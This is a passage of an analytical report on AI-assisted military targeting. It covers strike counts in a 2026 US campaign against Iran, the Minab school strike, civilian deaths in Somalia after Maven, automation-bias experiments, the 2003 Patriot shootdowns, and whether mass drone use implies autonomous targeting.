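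All of these totals are rounded, so the jump from 250 to 500 a day in late March may reflect when CENTCOM updated its count more than a change in the bombing. CSIS reportedly put the pace at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That fits the average since the start of the war, about 360 a day by 24 March, better than it fits the pace in that third week.

O'Connor (2026), in the *Newsweek* analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets at 13,000 "by the one-month mark". CENTCOM did not report that many until 6 April. It reported 13,000 combat flights on 1 April, and someone may have confused the two numbers. The count also covers only American strikes. Israel separately said it had struck more than 4,000 targets in about the same period, according to Rudaw.

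Counts of targets, munitions and flights measure different things. In the first 100 hours, American aircraft hit nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, or close to one each. That ratio can't hold everywhere, because a single target may be a bunker that needs several bombs or a compound with several buildings. Compounds are awkward for review because each counts as one target, but somebody has to establish what every building in it is.

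None of these figures shows how many targets software proposed. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces had struck more than 3,000 targets in the first days and had used AI widely in intelligence, targeting and logistics. Maven may have found some of those targets and only updated or ranked the rest, or assigned weapons to them.

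The opening day attracted the most alarm. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* calls its pace unmatched in other conflicts, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the tempo as unachievable by humans alone. That could be true of coordinating the strikes, but it is doubtful for reviewing the targets, which could be done in advance. In IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, General Dan Caine called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets. Even at eight hours per target, 20 people could review 1,000 targets in 50 working days. Over the longer run, the American pace was not unusual. At about 340 targets a day, it was close to the Israeli rate in Gaza.

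Reviewers had less time for the more than 4,000 dynamic targets, but there is no public account of how long anyone spent checking them.

By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon that American forces had largely exhausted the list of known targets in Iran, according to anonymous sources of the news site Axios. *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, includes this detail. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. A force that measures its progress by the number of targets it strikes has a reason to accept weaker ones when it runs short. There is no evidence that American forces did so, but in that situation a reviewer's freedom to reject targets matters more than the speed of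 the review.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The Arms Control Association reports more than 170 dead, and Wattan News Agency reports 156, including 120 children.

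The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An analyst using a 2012 image could reasonably have treated the building as part of the base. A newer image would have shown the wall and given the analyst reason to ask what was behind it.

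American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, according to the Arms Control Association. Wattan News Agency summarises other reports, also from American officials, that link the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings. The satellite images make old intelligence a plausible explanation, but only the officials' statements support the other two.

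Livingstone's article presents the strike as an example of a danger that a Ukrainian drone developer sees in semi-autonomous warfare. A Tomahawk flies to a location that its operators have entered, so whatever went wrong happened before launch, and probably well before. The school building was hit in the first hours of a campaign that had been planned for months or years, so it was very likely a target planned in advance, and its reviewers would not have had to rush. The number of reviewers and the minutes they had for each target therefore explain little about the Minab strike, unless planners rushed to extend the target list shortly before the war.

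The right remedy depends on what Maven did with this target. If it ranked an old database entry and passed it on, a rule that every target file expires on a set date unless someone checks it against a new image might have saved the school. If computer vision classified the building as military from a recent picture, the fault lies in how the software was tested. If a person saw a warning and approved the strike anyway, neither an expiry date nor better testing would have helped. The inquiry could presumably settle this from its records, including the date when someone last looked at the building.

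### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can't show whether such software makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's study for Airwars, published with The Intercept in November 2026, is a rare attempt to measure this. The Intercept's article gives the result in its title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), but that wording suggests a firmer link between AI and civilian deaths than the study can support.

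Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven reached the country in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures from The Intercept's version, and the last row here is calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
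| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose to about 3.2 times the earlier level, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but with so few strikes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

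The rules for strikes in Somalia changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar country where the rules changed but Maven didn't arrive. It also can't separate strikes that used the software from those that didn't, because the Pentagon keeps that information secret. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

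The study is evidence against the promise that Maven would protect civilians, though it does not show that the software killed more of them. A large improvement in accuracy should have lowered deaths per strike, but they rose. A defender of Maven could answer that the looser rules would have done even more damage without it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary mentions no data from the company to support this.

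The change in the rules is at least as relevant to target review as the arrival of the software. "Near certainty" is a standard for how much evidence a reviewer needs before approving a strike. An administration can lower that standard with a memorandum and, without buying any AI, get many more strikes from the same reviewers while a person still approves each one.

### What it means that a person decided

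The American military answers its critics by saying that people made every decision, and nothing in this record contradicts that. Officers authorised the bombings in Gaza, a commander called in the attack at Barisha, and no public evidence suggests that a machine ordered the strike on Minab. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

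Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the American research organisation CNA, warns that the technology can speed up existing errors if nobody reviews its output, according to Wattan News Agency's summary. His warning is also a better defence of the software than the military's own. It fits Minab, where the wall was built by 2016 and Maven first reached a war zone at the end of 2017. If the strike came from a file that nobody had updated, people made the original mistake, and it could have led to the same strike without AI. Lewis wants militaries to build tools into their systems for preventing civilian harm, not only for finding targets faster.

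But an old error can do more damage when a system spreads it faster. In September CNN reported that intelligence produced with AI had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The mistake was discovered only after the United States had moved forces to compel an inspection, and one source said the episode could have started a war. Wattan News Agency includes the case in its summary. The United States still had time to discover the mistake, but it would not have if a missile had already been in flight.

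Brianna Rosen, a former adviser at the National Security Council, told O'Connor that machines now influence decisions before they reach a human official. This is a problem for the claim that people decide. Officers using Lavender chose among names the software gave them, and by their own account they did not look at the intelligence behind those names. Joseph Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, says this is hard to fix because forces adopt the systems to make decisions faster, and careful verification slows them down again. Brennan accepts the military advantages but argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation.

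A military could answer much of this criticism without revealing sources or targets, by publishing how long reviews take and how many proposals its reviewers reject. The rejection rate would be especially informative. If about 10 percent of the names on Lavender's list were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected thousands of people, while reviewers who only confirmed that the target was male would have rejected very few. For Iran, a high rejection rate among the 4,000 dynamic targets would suggest that reviewers had the time and authority to refuse, while a rate near zero would mean either that Maven's proposals were remarkably good or that its users had stopped looking for mistakes. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have released a rejection rate.

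## Do human checks still catch errors when there are many targets?

A force with plenty of reviewers and plenty of time can still approve wrong targets, because a reviewer may look straight at a mistake and not notice it. The number that get through is:

wrong targets approved = targets × share wrong × share of errors the reviewer misses

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors approves 40 wrong targets, and one who catches 20 percent approves 80.

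The number of targets matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human process that might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If one in ten targets were wrong in both cases, and reviewers caught 60 percent of the errors, they would approve 4 wrong targets a year with the human process and 730 with the AI system. To approve only 4 with the AI system, they would have to catch 99.8 percent of its errors.

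Armed forces do not appear to publish how many errors their reviewers miss, so the evidence comes from experiments and a few well-investigated accidents. It suggests four reasons reviewers may miss errors: they defer to the machine, they run short of time, they stop noticing errors because errors are rare, or they see only the evidence the software has already used.

### Deferring to the machine

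Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), one of the few experimental studies of military personnel, found the opposite of what legal and ethical writers often assume, which is that this bias will make target reviewers approve whatever the machine recommends. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting.

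The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to rely on a machine. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detail about the information.

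This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. But a reviewer who is wary of a machine can still miss its mistakes, and a difference in approval rates doesn't show how many wrong targets people approved. The participants also knew nobody would die. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured errors more directly. They showed pictures of aircraft to 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and asked whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young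 people with some university education who had done the same task in 2022.

When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched about 8 percent of their answers to match it, while members of the public switched about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. They leave out cases in which the AI confirmed a wrong answer that someone had already chosen.

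The cadets also responded to their adviser's stated reliability, switching in 8.5 percent of rounds if the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" but in only 4.6 percent if it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. A commander would want target reviewers to behave similarly, although cadets answering a 12-minute survey for bonus points work under very different conditions from a targeting cell.

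Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure is probably much too high. They count 516 such rounds for the cadets, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets got any AI advice, including advice that matched their own choice. If those are the rounds they counted, a cadet who chose correctly and kept that choice after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting the advice.

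The comparison group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People who knew almost nothing about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. These are not error rates, since switching can be right or wrong, but they suggest that a short introductory course could make reviewers more deferential to AI than no course at all.

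*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

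| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how the military identifies targets, and the two differ greatly. The participants relied on a fading memory and could not check it. Those who gave in to the robot had started out less confident than those who held firm, with average ratings of about 49 out of 100 compared with 66. The cadets had a guide and a picture to compare, which may partly explain why they gave in much less often.

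However, reviewers can still miss errors when they have the evidence in view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. If target reviewers performed like the very experienced group, they would miss more than half of the software's errors.

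One possible remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, but the participants in Holbrook's experiments did that and most changed their minds anyway. Another is to make reviewers pause and think before they decide. According to *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers have studied such measures mainly in low-risk settings. The cadets' results make training look more promising, but West Point students differ from the public in many ways besides their courses, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown that training made the difference.

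### Too little time: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may explain only part of the increase. The checks of about 20 seconds that officers described in Gaza would be a severe case of time pressure. However, Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the outcome reflected how much uncertainty commanders accepted.

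The American Patriot air-defence system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the system had misidentified both planes as enemy missiles.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire, but had only about 60 seconds to decide (The Times, *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed*, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

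That procedure suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. But over 30 days in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified just one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, making nearly a third of its warnings wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with engaging two friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

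The crews also had little independent information to check a warning against. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, but the Defense Science Board says that this system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that the battery that hit the Tornado did not have its communications equipment, which was still in transit.

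*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, recounts that the Army laboratory recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, along with repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These recommendations were untested. The repairs and corridors seem at least as important as the extra control, because a crew with more authority but the same information on its screen would still have had little reason to doubt the warning.

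More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. In laboratory searches, however, people kept missing rare items even when researchers made them wait before answering (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The picture stayed the same during that wait, whereas the Tornado's path was producing new evidence every second. Extra review time is therefore most useful if reviewers use it to get another image or ask another unit.

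A force could reserve the extra time for uncertain cases. In the earlier example of 433 targets a day at ten minutes each, spending an hour on one target in ten would raise the number of reviewers needed from about 9 to 14. In Holbrook's results, the people who gave in to the robot tended to be the ones with doubts, which offers some support for choosing cases by the reviewer's own confidence. But this would not catch a wrong target if the software gave it high confidence and the reviewer was also sure, and nobody appears to have published a trial of this approach in targeting.

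### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Psychologists have studied people who search for rare things, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. For a target reviewer, the rare thing is a wrong proposal in a long run of correct ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts Wolfe and colleagues' finding that people missed the item they were looking for 7 percent of the time when it appeared in 50 percent of pictures, and 30 percent of the time when it appeared in only 1 percent.

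Professionals also miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, studies have put the miss rate as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for airport baggage screeners. People seem to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

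If the same rates applied to target review, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as the software improved, but fewer wrong targets would be approved. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and half are wrong. A reviewer who misses 7 percent of the errors catches 465 and approves 35 wrong targets. If only 1 percent are wrong and the reviewer misses 30 percent of the errors, the reviewer catches 7 and approves 3. The drop from 35 to 3 is almost entirely due to the better software, so a military that called its human reviewers the main safeguard in the second case would be overstating what they do.

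People can also defer more to software when it is highly reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Most attempts to help people find rare items have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including a display that used eye tracking to show searchers which areas they had not looked at. Adding a second searcher reduced misses in one study but not in another.

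Planting known examples has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 ordinary trials. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials and searched longer before concluding that there was no T, while false alarms stayed around 2 percent or lower. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials helped mainly by making the T seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

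Airports already do something similar, using software that projects fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners who miss too many have to take more training. In target review, a headquarters could insert files it knows are wrong, provided it had a foolproof way to remove them before anyone attacked. It would also learn how many errors its reviewers miss, which is the hardest number in the formula to obtain. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 46 and 74 percent.

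The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, planting helped most with the letter that was planted more often. Planted ambulances might therefore make reviewers better at spotting ambulances, but no better at noticing that a building's file relies on an old photograph. Planting can also make searchers too suspicious. Wolfe's team tested an earlier version of the method, in which bursts of frequent search targets with feedback improved detection but raised false alarms. A false alarm here would mean rejecting a valid target, which spares an enemy but does not kill a civilian.

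### Reviewers who see only the software's evidence

Even a careful, well-rested reviewer may have no way to discover an error. If the file contains only an outdated satellite image, as may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, the reviewer cannot see a wall built after the image was taken, however long they study it.

War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when software has already filtered the information a commander sees, the alternative targets "never appear at all". It distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

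The way software presents its results can by itself affect how people check them. Fingerprint examiners use software that searches a database and ranks the prints most similar to an unknown one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that when researchers secretly shuffled the ranking, examiners still spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the software's best match. Those examiners could at least see the other candidates, while a target reviewer may receive only the top one.

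This also limits what a second reviewer can do. In the example of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and the first reviewer approves 40 of those. If a second reviewer independently caught 60 percent of the 40, only 16 would remain. But if 30 of the 100 errors cannot be seen in the file, both reviewers would approve all 30. The first reviewer then caught 60 of the 70 visible errors, and an equally good colleague would catch eight or nine of the other ten, so about 31 wrong targets would still be approved. Giving the first reviewer a new image that exposed 20 of the 30 hidden errors would help more, reducing the total to about 23 without a second reviewer.

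These numbers are invented, but they show why independent evidence should be a priority where the data are weak. This evidence could be a recent image, a report from another kind of sensor, or the opinion of an analyst who has not seen the software's result. A second analyst who opens the same file on the same screen adds much less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. The laboratory work on aircraft pictures and mammograms does not show how large the benefit would be in targeting.

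Explanations from the software are a poorer substitute. In *Black Box Warfare*, more information about the system's sources made participants more willing to follow it, and according to the abstract, they also evaluated its recommendations more thoughtfully. That is an improvement if the sources are sound, but if they are out of date, a clear explanation based on them could make a reviewer more confident in a mistake. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

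### How people do without the software

Defenders of these systems can reply that people also make mistakes without software, so the right comparison is between error rates with and without it. That is a fair point, and several of the most alarming results do not provide this comparison. Holbrook's robot gave random advice, and no military would knowingly buy a system that did that. The radiologist study deliberately included many wrong suggestions.

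*Warning people about the risk of AI error* allows a better comparison, although its participants only classified samples of dark and light cells. The simulated AI was wrong about samples with 60 percent dark cells and right about the others. The table shows how often people made mistakes on two kinds of sample that were hard to classify.

| | 60% dark cells, AI wrong | 40% dark cells, AI right |
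|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 4% | 13% |
| People with the AI | 35% | 3% |
| People with the AI, warned that it could be wrong | 32% | 5% |

The AI prevented most of people's own mistakes when it was right but caused many new ones when it was wrong. On these figures, it would reduce total errors on hard samples if it was wrong about fewer than roughly a quarter of them. That assumes people would rely on it equally whatever its error rate, which the 2016 review gives some reason to doubt. Warning people barely helped while the errors were happening. It had a clearer effect in the second phase of the experiment, when the warned group misclassified 15 percent of the samples with 60 percent dark cells, compared with 24 percent for the unwarned group.

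Software helped less in a military example. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people on detecting undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible ones. They used the cues sensibly, but when alert they detected and classified threats no better with the cues than without them. Detection with the cues held up when people were tired, which could matter in a headquarters that works through the night.

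People can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The comparison also has to include the number of attacks. In a hypothetical case, a staff without software proposes 100 targets, 15 percent of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so they approve 6 wrong targets. With software, the staff proposes 1,000 targets and only 5 percent are wrong, but the reviewers have become more trusting and catch 40 percent of the errors, so they approve 30 wrong targets. The share of approved targets that are wrong falls from 6.6 percent to 3.1 percent, but the number of wrong targets approved is five times as high. The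 software prevents mistakes if the force would have attacked 1,000 targets anyway, but if the force attacks more because the software finds more targets, the number of mistakes can rise even though the error rate falls.

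## Do large numbers of weapons imply fully autonomous targeting?

People struggle to check even a few hundred targets properly, but a state's having millions of attack drones does not necessarily mean that it has given up on checking and lets the drones choose. A well-known argument can seem to show that it does, but that argument is that autonomy leads to large numbers of weapons, which doesn't establish that large numbers require autonomy.

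### Autonomy makes large numbers possible

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Russell (2019), in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer*, told a committee of the Dutch parliament that these weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise them individually. The number of people available therefore no longer limits how many weapons can attack at once. Russell estimated that two or three operators could launch a million small weapons, a job that would otherwise take two or three million people.

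The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) makes the same point with Kalashnikov rifles. A million rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them.

The argument is sound about supervision, but a force also needs people to build, store, transport and launch its weapons, and autonomy doesn't remove that need. In DARPA's swarm exercises, one commander could direct about a hundred robots, but other people had to change the batteries. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Russell calls the case of a million weapons speculative.

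Russell argues that if weapons need no individual supervision, a few people can use a great many of them. The converse is false, because a state can have a great many weapons that each need supervision. Armies own millions of rifles, for example, and a soldier aims each one.

Russell doesn't claim that large numbers of weapons imply full autonomy. The essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* explicitly excludes drones that people fly by remote control. Russell's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* also mentions corporate events where more than 3,000 small drones flew under central control. Those drones weren't weapons, but they show that a few people can put thousands of machines in the air without leaving any important choices to the machines.

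### Millions of drones with pilots

Ukraine is a good test case because it makes drones in enormous numbers. Its armed forces obtained 3 million FPV drones in 2025, almost two and a half times the figure for 2024, according to the defence minister, cited in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025). Counting all types, Ukraine built more than 4 million drones in 2025 and hoped to build more than 7 million in 2026, according to defence ministry figures in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026).

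Other figures for 2026 vary widely. TechRadar cites independent analysts who expected 5 or 6 million aerial and naval drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) puts factories' capacity, rather than their actual output, at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Deliveries do seem to have grown. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defense ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.

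People fly most small drones. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, writes that pilots steer most first-person-view (FPV) drones by radio or fibre-optic cable and leave only the last part of the flight to software.

The lowest of these totals, 4 million a year, is about 11,000 drones a day. If each crew flies ten a day, 1,100 crews can use them all. Choussat says that an FPV drone carrying explosives can usually stay in the air for about 15 minutes, so 11,000 flights take at most 2,750 hours. Spread over 24 hours, an average of about 115 drones would be in the air at once. At 20 million a year, the average would be about 570.

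If all 11,000 drones were instead launched within ten minutes, each of the 1,100 crews could fly only one, and 9,900 would have no pilot. Annual output is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is happening.

Ukraine doesn't seem to publish its number of drone crews, but the number of missions gives a rough idea. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, flew about 151,500 strike missions in October 2026, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). That is about 4,900 a day, or enough for 490 crews flying ten missions each. If 490 crews together hit a target every 41 seconds, each hits only about four a day, so the overall rate doesn't by itself imply that machines choose the targets.

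Units outside the branch also fly drones. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) gives the defence ministry's count of about 257,000 hits by the whole military in October, compared with the branch's 64,800. If the other units needed as many strike missions per hit as the branch did, Ukraine flew about 19,400 strike missions a day, which would require around 1,940 crews.

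These figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has obvious reasons to exaggerate its hits. But if it also exaggerated its missions, it would need fewer crews than this estimate suggests. The assumption that each crew makes ten flights a day matters more. At five flights a day, Ukraine would need about 3,900 crews, which still seems feasible for a country at war.

Ukraine and Russia have both been recruiting people for their drone forces. Ukraine once had no formal specialisation for drone operators, but it has since created separate military jobs for flying and supporting particular types of drone, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Its drone forces aim to make up 5% of the military (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*). In April 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia's drone forces had 101,000 people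 and were planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel*, 2026). Many of these people presumably launch, repair or transport drones rather than fly them. Still, recruitment on this scale would be odd if most drones no longer needed pilots.

### Preset coordinates and landmines

A force can also launch many weapons at once without assigning each a pilot or letting any of them choose a target. *One target down every 41 seconds* reports that Russia attacked Ukraine with 433 strike drones in one night at the start of November 2026. Choussat describes long-range Shahed-type drones as flying fixed paths. If all 433 worked that way, someone had entered their destinations before launch.

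As in the earlier staffing example, about nine people could review that many destinations in a day, and fewer could do it if several drones shared a target. This does not show that anyone in Russia makes such checks. It may also be impossible to call back a drone of this kind if an ambulance parks at its destination. But a person chose the destination, so this is not fully autonomous targeting, however many drones arrive together.

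Nobody reviews the individual victims of landmines. The people who lay a minefield choose its location, and each mine explodes when someone steps on it or drives over it. The trigger can be as simple as a pressure plate, so weapons can operate in large numbers and without human review even if they use no AI.

Landmines also fit one of the two tests that Russell gave the Dutch parliament for recognising an autonomous weapon, because the number of attacks can grow without more people to dispatch the weapons. The other test is whether a person who knows enough about the situation decides on each attack, which depends on the mine's trigger. A soldier who sets off a mine by wire can look at the victim first. Ten thousand such mines would each need a soldier's decision, while even a single mine with a pressure plate explodes without one.

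### Comparing the weapons with the people available

A better test than the size of the stock is to compare the number of weapons that need a target at the same time with the number that people could control:

control ratio = weapons choosing targets at the same time ÷ (operators × fan-out)

The top line includes weapons whose targets have not yet been chosen, whether a pilot or software will choose them. Drones that fly to preset coordinates don't count. The fan-out here, meaning the number of weapons one operator can handle at once, has to allow time for checking each target as well as steering.

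The table applies the ratio to several cases. In the first, a third of the 1,100 crews, about 370, are assumed to be on duty at any time, and in the second, all of them are. The third case is the brigade from earlier sections, whose ten reviewers can each check ten vehicles in the five minutes available.

| Case | Weapons choosing targets at once | Operators × fan-out | Control ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
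| 4 million piloted drones a year, launched evenly | 115 | 370 × 1 | 0.3 |
| One day's supply launched within ten minutes | 11,000 | 1,100 × 1 | 10 |
| 100 drones against a column | 100 | 10 × 10 | 1 |
| 433 drones with preset coordinates | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Russell's million weapons, three operators | 1,000,000 | 3 × 31 | About 11,000 |

The last row uses an optimistic estimate of how many drones one operator can handle. That estimate, a fan-out of 31, came from an example in which a drone needed ten seconds of attention every five minutes.

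If the ratio is well above 1, it is implausible that people are controlling the choice of each target. A ratio slightly above 1 means little, because the result depends heavily on fan-out. Suppose 50 operators send out 1,000 drones that all need targets. The ratio is 20 if each operator can handle one drone, 3.3 if checks take one minute and fan-out is 6, and 0.65 if checks take ten seconds and fan-out is 31. Someone defending the attack could bring the ratio below 1 by claiming that ten seconds is enough for a check.

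Even a very high ratio of weapons to people doesn't prove that targeting is fully autonomous. A commander may have authorised an attack on a column of tanks as a group. One supervisor could not judge each target for 1,000 drones, but might be able to stop all of them with a single command if the whole attack was going wrong.

A low ratio shows only that a force had enough people to review each target. Their reviews may still have been careless, as the 20-second checks reported from Gaza suggest.

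Whether a given number of drones implies full autonomy also depends on who launches them. Russell points out that a small terrorist group can use only a few remotely piloted weapons but a great many autonomous ones. If a group of 20 people sent 1,000 drones after separate moving targets at the same moment, there would be 50 drones per pilot even if every member were a pilot. If Ukraine did the same, every drone might have a pilot, since Ukraine probably has well over 1,000 crews.

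### Judging autonomy from the behaviour of massed drones

Outsiders rarely know how many operators took part in an attack, but they may be able to watch the drones. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, suggests using these observations as evidence. He argues that when hundreds of drones attack together, individual operators are unlikely to be controlling each one, because people probably can't control or coordinate so many at once.

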